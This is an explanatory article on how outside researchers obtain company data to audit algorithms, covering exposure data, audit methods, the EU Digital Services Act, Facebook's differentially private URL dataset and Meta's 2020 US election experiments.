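# How outside researchers get company data to study and audit algorithms

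## What outside researchers cannot see, and how they get data

Software now determines which posts people see on social media, what a ride-hailing driver earns for a trip, which job applications reach a human reader and how a chatbot answers a question. Many of the people who want to know whether this software discriminates, misleads or does harm work at universities, newspapers or charities. *Outside researchers* are people who study a system without working for the company that runs it. Their usual method is the *algorithm audit*, a systematic test of what a deployed algorithm does, against a stated question or standard.

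A company holds most of the evidence needed to test its algorithms. It has records of what they did, and it can change them for some users and observe the effects. Outside researchers get parts of this evidence in several ways, and a different party controls access in each case.

### What the company records

Take a social media feed. Each time somebody opens the app, a *ranking system*, the software that chooses and orders what a user sees, assembles a fresh page. X, formerly Twitter, has published a large part of the code for its own system, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how a post travels through it. The system first gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It discards posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen. A machine-learning model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of 15 kinds of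 engagement, such as a like or a reply. The basic score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each p is one of the probabilities and each w is a weight that X sets. The system then applies further multipliers to the score. With the default settings, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score. The system then builds the feed from the ranked posts and adds adverts.

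Companies log much of this. *Platform Datasets* (Motyl, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a guide written for the European Digital Media Observatory, describes a typical arrangement. One large table has a row for every event, with a user number, a session number, the type of event, a post number and the time. In the guide's invented example, user 12 views post 93 at 00:20:15 and likes it five seconds later. Analysts join these rows to other tables that describe the users and the posts, including software's estimate of how likely a post is to break the rules. Large platforms typically also log how long a post stays on the screen. They also run *A/B tests*, experiments in which a company randomly gives users different versions of its product and compares them.

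Outsiders can see little of this. Companies keep the candidates, their scores and the weights private. X's published code sets every weight to zero and takes the real values from a configuration outside the release, so readers can tell which kinds of engagement the system predicts but not which ones raise a post's score. The public can see some of what users did, mainly likes, comments and shares, but not their pauses, their clicks or which posts they hid. A/B test results are available only when the company publishes them. Someone with an ordinary account can see their own feed but not what the system showed other people.

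### Two posts with the same number of likes

The most important missing records are *exposure data*, the records of what the system showed each user, as opposed to what people posted or liked. Suppose two posts have 1,000 likes each, but the system showed the first 10,000 times and the second 100,000 times. Judged by likes alone, they are equally popular. Exposure data would show that one in ten showings of the first post led to a like, compared with one in a hundred for the second, which got as many likes because the system showed it ten times as often. If the second post contained a false health claim, a researcher who used likes to gauge its spread would underestimate it by a factor of ten relative to the first.

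A researcher with API access could, however, often discover the 10,000 and the 100,000 in the example. An *API* is an interface through which a program requests data from a company's servers. Many companies offer one, and some offer a *research API* for approved researchers under special terms. Motyl and colleagues list total views among the fields that Facebook and TikTok return. TikTok warns that its counts can lag by up to ten days, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026).

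A post's total views don't show who the viewers were or how the post reached them. If one post gets more views than another but its author has ten times as many followers, the ranking system may have treated the two posts alike. To find out, a researcher needs to know for each view whether the viewer follows the author, searched for the post or got it as a recommendation. Motyl and colleagues found no such breakdown in TikTok's research API. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* reports that the APIs also omit signs that a platform has flagged a post or reduced its distribution.

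Researchers without exposure data have to estimate it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a simple rule for Twitter users:

posts seen in a period = a × (retweets in the period before) + b

The result is rounded, and the study picks a and b so that its model fits the data. This is a reasonable start, but it gives the same number to someone who scrolls for hours without retweeting and to someone who opens the app once. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) had the same problem with local news posts on VKontakte, a Russian social network. Activity two steps away in a user's network helped predict whether that user would like a post. Algorithmic promotion could explain the pattern, but the authors had not seen the feeds or the ranking scores, so they left this as a conjecture.

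### Why exposure data do not establish an effect

Suppose a company hands over complete exposure data, and they show that people who saw many angry posts in January wrote angrier posts in February. This doesn't establish that the feed made them angrier, because the ranking system picks posts by predicted engagement and so shows angry posts to people who already react to them. Their anger may have come first. The VKontakte study names other possible explanations: friends tend to resemble one another, and they may all be reacting to the same outside event. More data of the same kind will not remove these problems.

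Randomly assigning users to different versions of a feed isolates the feed's effect. If chance decides who sees fewer angry posts, the two groups are otherwise the same on average, so a later difference between them is an effect of the feed.

Facebook ran an experiment of this kind in January 2012 to test whether the emotions in people's feeds change the emotions they express. Adam Kramer, who worked at the company, published it with two academics from Cornell University as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). For one week, the company altered the feeds of 689,003 users. A word-counting program classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. In one experiment, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of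 a given viewing of the feed, depending on the user's ID number. A parallel experiment did the same with negative posts.

Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds lost posts at random, regardless of emotion. This controlled for any effect of a shorter feed. Since 46.8% of posts contained positive words, the right comparison for someone who lost 10% of the positive posts was someone who lost 4.68% of all posts. The groups had not differed in emotional expression during the week before the experiments.

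When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their updates fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. These effects were tiny, at most 0.02 of a standard deviation, but the researchers argued that at Facebook's scale even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

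Word counts are too crude a measure of feeling to support the term "emotional contagion". The causal finding about words is much firmer. The experiment required about 155,000 active posters in each group and control over what the feed showed, and outside researchers had neither. According to the paper, all three authors designed the experiment, but Kramer alone ran it and analysed the data.

Insiders also worked under looser rules. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. After publication, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt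 out. He added that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the US rules on research with human subjects.

### How researchers classify audits

According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), an A/B test studies how users respond, while an algorithm audit usually studies the system itself, from outside and often without the company's consent. Auditors observe the system's outputs and rely on theory to infer what those outputs mean for people.

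The method comes from field experiments on discrimination, in which researchers send employers matched job applications under different names. Metaxa and colleagues describe an early online version by Latanya Sweeney, then a professor at Harvard. She collected the adverts that Google served for more than 2,000 real names and found them up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for a Black-sounding name than for a white-sounding one. She could not determine the reason from her audit. Advertisers might have targeted Black-sounding names, or Google's software might have learned which wording drew the most clicks.

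Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, an earlier paper with the same title, set out five designs:

- In a *code audit*, researchers obtain and examine the algorithm itself.
- In a *noninvasive user audit*, they ask users about their experience, or collect what users agree to share.
- In a *scraping audit*, they send repeated queries to a platform and record the results. *Scraping* is the automated collection of what a website or app displays.
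- In a *sock puppet audit*, they use programs that pose as users. A *sockpuppet account* is an account that researchers run in order to record what the system shows it.
- In a *crowdsourced audit*, they recruit real people to carry out the tests.

Sandvig and colleagues thought the last design the most promising, largely for legal reasons. As they read US computer-crime law in 2014, researchers risked prosecution if they wrote a program to act like a user, but probably not if they paid people to perform the same actions. They also noted that user surveys and plain scraping lack random assignment, which makes it hard to establish cause with either method.

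Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, sorted 62 published audits using a slightly different list of methods. The list drops the user survey and adds the "carrier puppet", a fake user whose actions affect real users. Of the 62 audits, 25 examined search engines and only eight examined recommendation systems.

Code audits have stayed rare. A later review, *WEIRD Audits?* (2024), found 32 crowdsourced studies of online platforms and only one code audit, which examined open-source news apps. Sandvig and colleagues had doubted that researchers would learn much from reading code, since an algorithm's behaviour depends on the data it runs on. X's release supports their view, because it left out the weights. Researchers make a similar distinction for AI models between *black-box access*, which only lets them send inputs to a model and see its outputs, and *white-box access*, which lets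 them inspect its internal parameters and activations.

### Routes to the data

The academic designs describe what researchers do. They say less about who has to agree first, which in practice often matters more.

| Route | Who decides | What the researcher can see |
|---|---|---|
| Company release | The company | The files or code it chooses to publish, often without the settings in live use |
| Joint study | The company and its academic partners | Potentially exposure data and randomised experiments, within the design both sides accept |
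| Research API | The company, within the limits of the law | Public posts with totals of likes, shares and often views; rarely who saw a post or why |
| Scraping and sockpuppets | The researcher, at some legal risk and only while the company fails to block it | Whatever the page displays, including the order of posts in the researcher's own test accounts |
| Data donation | Individual users | The donors' own records, sometimes including what they saw |
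| Records from a customer | The customer, such as a hospital that bought the software | Inputs, outputs and sometimes outcomes for that customer alone |
| Paid audit | The company, which hires the auditor, sometimes because a law requires it | Internal documents, staff and systems for the auditor; usually only a report for everyone else |
| Legal order | A regulator or a court | Any internal records that the order covers |

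In *data donation*, users give researchers their own records of using a service. These records show real feeds, but only those of people willing to take part. Sockpuppets are simulated users run by scripts, so they need no volunteers but do not show real people's feeds. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes how simulated users interact with the platform and researchers compare the recommendations each one receives. Because the researchers control each account's behaviour, they can show that a particular action changes the recommendations. They cannot learn how the recommendations affect a person, since a script has no mood or opinions to change.

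According to an article on Verfassungsblog (2025), scraping also captures page design and the ranking of content, which APIs leave out. Another weakness of API queries, according to *Seeing in the dark*, is that researchers must already know what to search for. For sensitive records, a company or regulator may require researchers to use a *secure environment*, a controlled computer system where they can analyse data but not take it away.

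Paid auditors get more access to a company than outside researchers do. Under the standard that the first European platform audits followed, their techniques include inspecting documents and samples of code, questioning managers and repeating procedures, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026). Solarova and colleagues also warn that an auditor may come to depend on the company that pays the fee.

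Legal orders to disclose how an algorithm works predate the web. American Airlines once ran SABRE, a booking system that travel agents used for many airlines, and rigged its display to favour the company's own flights. Sandvig and colleagues recount that in 1984 a US regulator required such systems to disclose, to anyone who asked, the criteria they used to rank flights and the weight given to each.

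The nearest modern counterpart is the *Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the EU's 2022 law on online services. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026), a write-up of a conference talk, puts the number of these services at about 25 by September 2026, including social networks, shopping sites, Google and ChatGPT. The Act lets researchers request data to study *systemic risks*, which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list as the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections and civic debate, public security, gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being. *Article 40(12)* gives eligible researchers, including those at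 non-profit bodies, access to data that are publicly visible on the service. *Article 40(4)* covers internal data, and only researchers who belong to a research organisation can apply. They apply to a *Digital Services Coordinator*, the national regulator that applies the DSA and vets researchers. The coordinator in the company's home country can then order the company to provide the data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data researchers may request, including each user's exposure history and the results of A/B tests. Bruns reports that the coordinators had approved no Article 40(4) applications as of mid-September 2026.

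## Facebook's data release through Social Science One, 2018 to 2021

In 2020, two years before the EU adopted the DSA, Facebook gave outside researchers a very large set of data on what users had been shown, under a voluntary agreement. The agreement grew out of a scandal in which an academic had misused Facebook data.

### From Cambridge Analytica to a two-part plan

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had run a quiz app on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook's rules at the time let such apps also collect data about users' friends. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, in breach of his agreement with Facebook. Newspapers reported this in March 2018. In April, Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected, and it restricted its APIs for pages, groups and events, which many researchers had relied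 on.

Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, was visiting Facebook to ask for more data when the story broke. King (2022) recalls, in slides for a later talk titled *Statistically Valid Inferences from Privacy Protected Data*, that he received an email asking what to do about the story. Three days later, the company asked whether he could study the 2016 election.

King wanted full access to the data and the freedom to publish without Facebook's approval. Companies rarely give both to the same person. Employees and consultants get access but need permission to publish, and independent academics can publish but lack the data. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (2019), King and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, proposed dividing the two between different groups. A few senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever they needed inside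 the company and give up the right to publish from what they saw. They would work out which questions the data could answer, choose projects after peer review, vouch for the data and tell the public if Facebook broke its word. The researchers they chose would get a narrower set of data and publish freely. King and Persily founded Social Science One to run the scheme.

Eight foundations, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, agreed to pay for the research. They pooled their money so that none of them funded a particular study. Facebook would therefore neither fund researchers nor choose their projects. It kept only a limited review before publication, to check that papers did not disclose confidential or user data (Facebook, 2020).

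Facebook still had considerable influence. It appointed the first co-chairs with the foundations, had a say in the general topic and could object to projects that touched on lawsuits, privacy or trade secrets. It also described the focus as "entirely prospective", meaning upcoming elections. That excluded the 2016 election, the subject it had first raised with King, and the data it eventually released began in January 2017. King and Persily defended such limits, arguing that no company would take part without them and that charities and governments also choose the topics they fund. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, thought the model was reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals, but perhaps not for all data.

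### The dispute over privacy

The partners announced the scheme in April 2018. King and Persily expected the data to take about two months to prepare, but it took twenty. Twelve research projects won approval in 2019, before the full dataset existed. That August the foundations threatened to withdraw unless Facebook delivered by the end of September. Facebook missed the deadline, and in December Social Science One's co-chairs and European advisers publicly called the situation "untenable".

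King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that much of the time was spent arguing about privacy law. Facebook was subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and to a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. At times it held that these rules barred researchers from analysing data about individuals, even after it had removed names or combined records into totals. King and Persily disagreed. They had thought it enough to release totals for each link, vet the researchers and monitor every analysis.

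Facebook had good reasons for caution. An academic had caused the scandal, and the company had paid a $5 billion fine afterwards. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) point out in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* that the links someone shares or likes can reveal their politics or sexual orientation. Removing names gives little protection, because anyone who knows a few of the links a person shared may be able to find that person's row in the data and read the rest. Nobody can recall a dataset once it has leaked. King and Persily conceded that Facebook, not they, would bear the consequences if their reading of the law proved wrong. They asked regulators to create a legal safe harbour for research and to make companies share data.

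The partners first planned to use *k-anonymity*, which hides each person in a group of at least k people with the same recorded characteristics. Privacy experts objected that this offered no substantive guarantee. After more than a year of discussion, the two sides settled on *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to the results.

### What the dataset contained

*Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* (Messing, 2020) dates the dataset's launch to 17 January 2020, and Facebook announced it publicly on 13 February. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* gives the number of web links as 37,983,353 (Facebook's parent company was renamed Meta in 2021). The first release covered data up to the end of July 2019 and contained more than 10 trillion numbers.

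One table listed each link's address and title, when somebody first posted it, any verdict from fact-checkers, and how many users had reported it as false news, spam or hate speech. A second table described the audience. According to Meta's *Private environment data tables*, each row covered one link in one country and one month, for one gender and age bracket. For US users, Facebook also estimated political leaning on a five-point scale, from their connections to pages whose audiences resembled those of known politicians. Each row gave the number of people who had viewed, clicked on, liked, commented on or shared the link, and the number who had shared it without clicking.

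The release was unusual because it included view counts. Researchers could compare how many older conservatives, for example, saw a link with how many clicked on it. But they could not download the table and had to query it on a platform that Facebook operated.

Facebook included a link in the release if its number of public shares, plus a small random number, exceeded 100. Some links lead to private photo albums or payment pages, and Facebook reasoned that few of those would get 100 public shares.

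### How differential privacy works

Suppose a table shows that 51 members of a small group viewed a page about an illness. Someone who knows that exactly 50 members other than Anna viewed it can work out that Anna did too. If the publisher adds or subtracts a random number that is usually much larger than one, the table might show 38 or 70 whether or not Anna viewed the page, so it reveals almost nothing about her.

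The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in that one includes a particular person's records and the other does not. Let M be the randomised procedure that turns a dataset into published results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε limits how much one person's records can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small extra allowance. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (Karrer, Kifer and colleagues, 2022) uses ε = 0.349 and δ = 0.00001 for the view counts. Since e^0.349 is about 1.42, one person's views can make any result at most 42% more likely, plus the allowance of one in 100,000.

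Facebook's formal guarantee was weaker than the definition above because it protected single actions, such as one person viewing one link, rather than everything a person had done. The company set the noise level so that 99% of users would get close to the full protection. Kifer and colleagues considered this a principled compromise. Facebook had hired four of the five as advisers and employed the fifth, Messing, for part of the drafting, but the advisers kept editorial control.

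People view many more links than they like or share, so it takes much more noise to hide one heavy user's views. The noise has a standard deviation of 10 for most actions and 2,228 for views, according to the dataset's codebook. It averages zero, and its standard deviation is the same in every cell, however large the true count. The table shows how the noise affects view counts.

| What the researcher looks at | True views | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise as a share of the true figure |
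|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 50 | 2,228 | 4,456% |
| One cell | 50,000 | 2,228 | 4.5% |
| Sum of 10,000 cells with 50 views each | 500,000 | 222,800 | 45% |
| Sum of 1,000,000 cells with 50 views each | 50,000,000 | 2,228,000 | 4.5% |

The published figure for the first cell would lie between about −4,300 and 4,400 in 95% of cases, and it would be negative almost half the time. Facebook deliberately left negative counts in, because replacing them with zero would push every total upwards. For the cell with 50,000 views, the range would be about 45,600 to 54,400, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

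Sums become more reliable because some of the errors cancel out. When a researcher adds n cells, the noise grows with the square root of n, while the true total grows with n. This works only if the cells contain views. In the first release, a link had 651 cells in a single country (3 genders × 7 age groups × 31 months). Most links attract little attention after their first month, so many of those cells had a true count of zero, but Facebook added noise to them all. The noise in the link's total therefore had a standard deviation of about 57,000 views. Meta suggested counting only the first month or so after the first post, which covers at most two calendar months and reduces the standard deviation to about 14,400 views.

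Critics found some of this noise pointless because CrowdTangle, another Facebook tool, gave researchers exact counts of likes and shares for public posts. That objection is fair for public likes, but it does not apply to views and clicks, which users had never made public.

### Which questions survived the noise

The dataset suited questions about large groups and popular websites. *Measuring the ideology of audiences for web links and domains* used it to estimate the political leaning of websites' audiences, and its estimates correlated with existing measures at above 0.87. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) used a later release to follow 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. The sites' totals were so large that the noise hardly mattered. The gap between the news that liberals and conservatives clicked on mostly narrowed, but it widened around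 early 2018 and widened sharply in early 2020. Facebook made major changes to its ranking system at around those times, but Fraxanet and colleagues could not tell whether the changes had caused the shifts.

Researchers could learn little from the tables about a false story with a few hundred views in one age group in one town, or about a campaign that relied on a few obscure links. The tables also did not follow individuals over time, so researchers could not use them to tell whether people who saw false news later behaved differently. The release included no randomised experiments. Facebook ran those with selected academics in its study of the 2020 US election.

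King and Persily compared the noisy data to a large sample from the original. The comparison holds for big totals, but regressions need a correction first, because noise in an explanatory variable distorts the results even in an enormous dataset. Suppose a researcher wants to know how some outcome Y changes with the true number of views, Z, but sees only X = Z + noise. An ordinary regression of Y on X will on average find

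true effect × variance of Z / (variance of Z + variance of the noise)

If true view counts vary as much as the noise does, the researcher will find only half the effect. With several noisy variables, an estimate can also be too large or have the wrong sign.

Georgina Evans, then a doctoral student at Harvard, and King set out a correction in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*. It relies on the fact that Facebook published the amount of noise. Their estimate of the effect is

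β̃ = (X′X/n − S²)⁻¹ × (X′Y/n)

Here n is the number of observations and S² is the known variance of the noise. With one variable, measured from its average, X′X/n is the variance of the noisy counts. Subtracting S² gives an estimate of the variance of the true counts, and dividing by that estimate restores the missing half of the effect. The correction can't recover the information lost to the noise, so the corrected estimates have larger margins of error.

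The formula does not directly cover ratios, such as the share of a link's viewers who were over 65. In *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases, II*, Evans and King (2020) extended it to ratios by estimating how much noise comes from the numerator and denominator. In simulations with 100,000 observations, the error of ordinary regression grew as they added noise, while their estimate stayed close to the true value. The extension assumes the noise is moderate compared with the counts, so it is little help with nearly empty cells.

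### What the 100-share threshold did

The threshold for including links caused a problem that correcting for noise could not solve. In *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021) compared the dataset with records from Nielsen, a market-research company that tracked the web browsing of a representative panel of Americans. They randomly sampled 1,000 links that panel members had clicked on in Facebook's feed in December 2018 and sorted them by website. They then did the same with only the sampled links that also appeared in Facebook's dataset.

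| Share of clicks, December 2018 | Fake news | Other news | Not news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen sample | 2.5% | 24% | 74% |
| Nielsen sample, only links also in Facebook's dataset | 7% | 39% | 55% |
| Facebook's dataset | 10% | 38% | 52% |

The share of fake news in Facebook's dataset was four times that in the Nielsen sample. The middle row suggests that the threshold explains most of the difference. Facebook's dataset included 84% of the sample's fake-news links, compared with 23% of its non-news links. People tend to post fake news publicly, but they may click on a shopping advert without ever sharing it. The exact ratio is uncertain because 2.5% of such a small sample is only about 25 links, and Nielsen covered desktop computers but not phones.

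The threshold also makes comparisons between countries risky, because a false story reaches 100 shares more easily in India than in a small country. To address this while still hiding private pages, Allen and colleagues suggested that Facebook publish the website's name but not the full address for links below the threshold.

### The missing American users

In September 2021, Facebook told researchers that the dataset had left out about half of its US users. It had excluded people whose political leaning Facebook could not estimate because they had too little contact with political pages. The New York Times reported that month that Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, had found the fault. He compared the dataset with a report Facebook had published in August on the most widely viewed content in the US, and the figures did not match. Facebook blamed a technical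 error and apologised.

Researchers had by then worked with the data for a year and a half, and some feared for their projects. A comparison of liberals with conservatives could still be valid, because both groups were in the data, but any figure for Americans as a whole was wrong because it described only the more politically engaged users. Later versions of the dataset include the missing group. Fraxanet and colleagues found that its view count for news links was three times higher than that of users with a known leaning, but its total of likes, shares and comments was similar. A study that used the faulty data to measure how often Americans reacted to the news they saw would therefore have greatly overestimated the rate.

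The error also affects the comparison with Nielsen, published in July 2021. The missing users may account for some of the gap between 7% and 10% in the table. They cannot explain the rise from 2.5% to 7%, because Allen and colleagues calculated both of those figures from Nielsen's clicks.

Evans and King's formula corrects for noise of a known size, so it could not correct for people whose absence from the data nobody had noticed. The noise may also have hidden the error, because researchers expected individual figures to look odd. Under the original plan, senior academics with inside access were to vouch for the data, but an outside researcher found the error by comparing the dataset with a report that Facebook had published for another purpose.

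## Meta's joint study of the 2020 US election

Facebook's dataset of web links showed what groups of users had seen, but not whether seeing it had changed their views. In August 2020 the company, now Meta, announced a study that could test this with randomised experiments. Its researchers and 17 outside academics would alter the feeds of consenting users around the presidential election and survey them about politics.

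### Who controlled what

Researchers at Meta started the project, and King and Persily of Social Science One recommended Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead it, according to Reissman in *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker both chaired Social Science One committees, and they recruited 15 colleagues from the same network. Facebook (2020) stressed that it had not selected the researchers. But Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project at the company's invitation, told Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that one could regard members of Social Science One as people Meta had already vetted.

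Meta paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection. The academics took no money from Meta for their work, and universities and foundations covered extra costs such as research assistants. But disclosures published with *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project, list six academics, including Stroud and Tucker, who had earlier received research funding from Meta.

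Academics who work with a platform often become temporary employees, which lets them handle its raw data. This team refused because it wanted to avoid any financial tie to Meta. Without access to individual users' raw records, the academics depended more on Meta's staff, who wrote the code that turned those records into usable data. The academics reviewed that code, and sometimes watched over a shared screen while a Meta researcher ran an analysis.

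The team registered its analysis plans before any data were available. The plans fixed the hypotheses, outcomes and statistical tests, so nobody could drop an unwelcome outcome without readers noticing. The lead academic authors had the final say over the plans and the papers' text. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, says Meta could reject a proposed design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds. As with the Social Science One dataset, Meta could review drafts for confidential or personal information but could not block a result. Wagner watched more than 500 hours of meetings, read emails and drafts, and carried out 41 interviews.

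### Changing the feed, or leaving it

Nearly 200,000 people agreed to take part, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that this was about 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. The researchers assigned groups of participants to different experiments, three of which changed people's feeds for about three months around the election.

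One group received a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top, and spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

Another group saw no reshared posts. Their feeds contained less political news and less material from untrustworthy sources. According to Iyer, people in this group also knew less about recent news.

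The third change reduced what people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested it on 23,377 users in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Facebook's software scored each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and each page or group by the average score of its audience. The researchers counted sources at 0.4 or below as liberal and at 0.6 or above as conservative. They then pushed everything from like-minded sources, including posts unrelated to politics, as far down the feed as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty.

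The table shows how each change affected the mix of sources on Facebook. "Cross-cutting" sources lean the opposite way from the user.

| Feed | Content from like-minded sources | Content from cross-cutting sources |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

Only the last change made people see more content from the other side, though more of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning. Participants also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained.

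None of the three changes had a detectable effect on *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The researchers also did not find an effect on how far apart people stood on political issues.

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that paid people to stay off the platforms. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform being studied. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks away.

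Leaving Facebook reduced political participation by 0.167 of a standard deviation, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. It also lowered their scores on a test of news knowledge by 0.098 of a standard deviation. For comparison, college graduates scored 0.54 of a standard deviation higher on the test than other participants. People who left Facebook may also have become slightly better at telling true statements from false ones, but the evidence for this was weaker. Turnout and polarisation did not change detectably.

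People who left Facebook reported slightly fewer votes for Donald Trump, equivalent to 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden. On its own, this result had a p-value of 0.015, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. But the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely it is that one will pass by chance, so the registered plan required a correction, which raised the figure to 0.076. This fell just short of the team's own standard, so Allcott and colleagues reported that Facebook "may have" affected the vote. Without a registered plan, a team could have presented the uncorrected result as a discovery.

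### Which news liberals and conservatives saw

The project also included an observational study, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*. It covered 208 million US adults whose politics Facebook could estimate, and political news links shared between September 2020 and February 2021. For each link, the researchers compared the people who could have seen it, those who did see it and those who reacted to it. Outsiders could not have made this comparison, because only the company knows which posts a user could have seen but didn't.

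The news available to liberals and conservatives partly differed, the news they saw differed more, and the news they reacted to differed most. People choose their friends and pages, and the ranking system learns from their clicks. Iyer quotes the study's conclusion that both users' choices and the ranking system contributed to the division, but because the study was not an experiment, it could not establish how much each contributed.

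Far more sources also had almost entirely conservative audiences than almost entirely liberal ones. Fortune (2023) reported that 97% of the political news sources that fact-checkers had caught spreading misinformation were more popular with conservatives. The study included only links with more than 100 shares. A similar threshold had inflated the proportion of fake news in Facebook's earlier dataset, so these figures are a better guide to widely shared news than to everything people saw.

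Nyhan and colleagues found that political content made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw in the feed. The median user got 50.4% of all content from like-minded sources, but only about one user in five got more than 75% from them.

### What the null results can rule out

When an experiment detects no effect, readers need to know how small an effect it could have detected. Nyhan and colleagues tested the effect of showing people fewer like-minded posts in autumn 2020. They could rule out changes of 0.12 of a standard deviation or more on all eight of their main measures of attitudes, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. None of the 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with stronger political views, was significant after correction.

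Effects that are tiny compared with the differences between individuals could still matter when compared with the national trend. Allcott and colleagues estimated that leaving Facebook for five weeks lowered affective polarisation by 0.031 of a standard deviation, with a 95% range from 0.062 to roughly zero. They also cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the US has grown by 0.021 of a standard deviation a year since 1978. Five weeks away from Facebook could have offset anywhere from none to almost three years of that growth.

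Facebook's ranking system may also have shaped whom people followed and what they believed before the experiments began, and changing it for three months might not reverse those effects. Researchers who later studied X's feed suspected the same, according to PsyPost (2026). Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between newer and longer-term users, which is some evidence against this, although few Americans in 2020 were new to Facebook.

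Comparing groups in an experiment can also miss effects on society as a whole. Suppose the ranking system rewards angry posts, and politicians and newspapers respond by becoming angrier. People in both groups will encounter that anger, on Facebook or on television, so the comparison will not reveal it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials in general can miss such effects. The chronological feed experiment had a related problem, because participants' friends still had ranked feeds and chose what to share from them.

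The timing may also have mattered. Wagner thought researchers were least likely to see polarisation fall during an election campaign. An earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, had found that leaving Facebook reduced polarisation on issues by 0.10 of a standard deviation. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues could rule out a reduction of 0.04 or more. They suggest the results differed because people heard about politics everywhere during a presidential election, or because the two studies asked about different issues.

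Meta drew a broad conclusion despite these limits. According to Tech Policy Press, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner objected that hardly anyone had claimed social media was the sole cause. The journal *Science*, which had published three of the first four papers, also disagreed with Clegg's reading. The academics had persuaded Meta not to release his statement before the papers came out.

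Later papers have made it less likely that the null results arose because the changes to the feed were too weak. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, cut people's exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70%. They found no measurable effects, even among people who had previously seen a lot of it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political adverts for six weeks from the feeds of random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They detected no effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or campaign donations.

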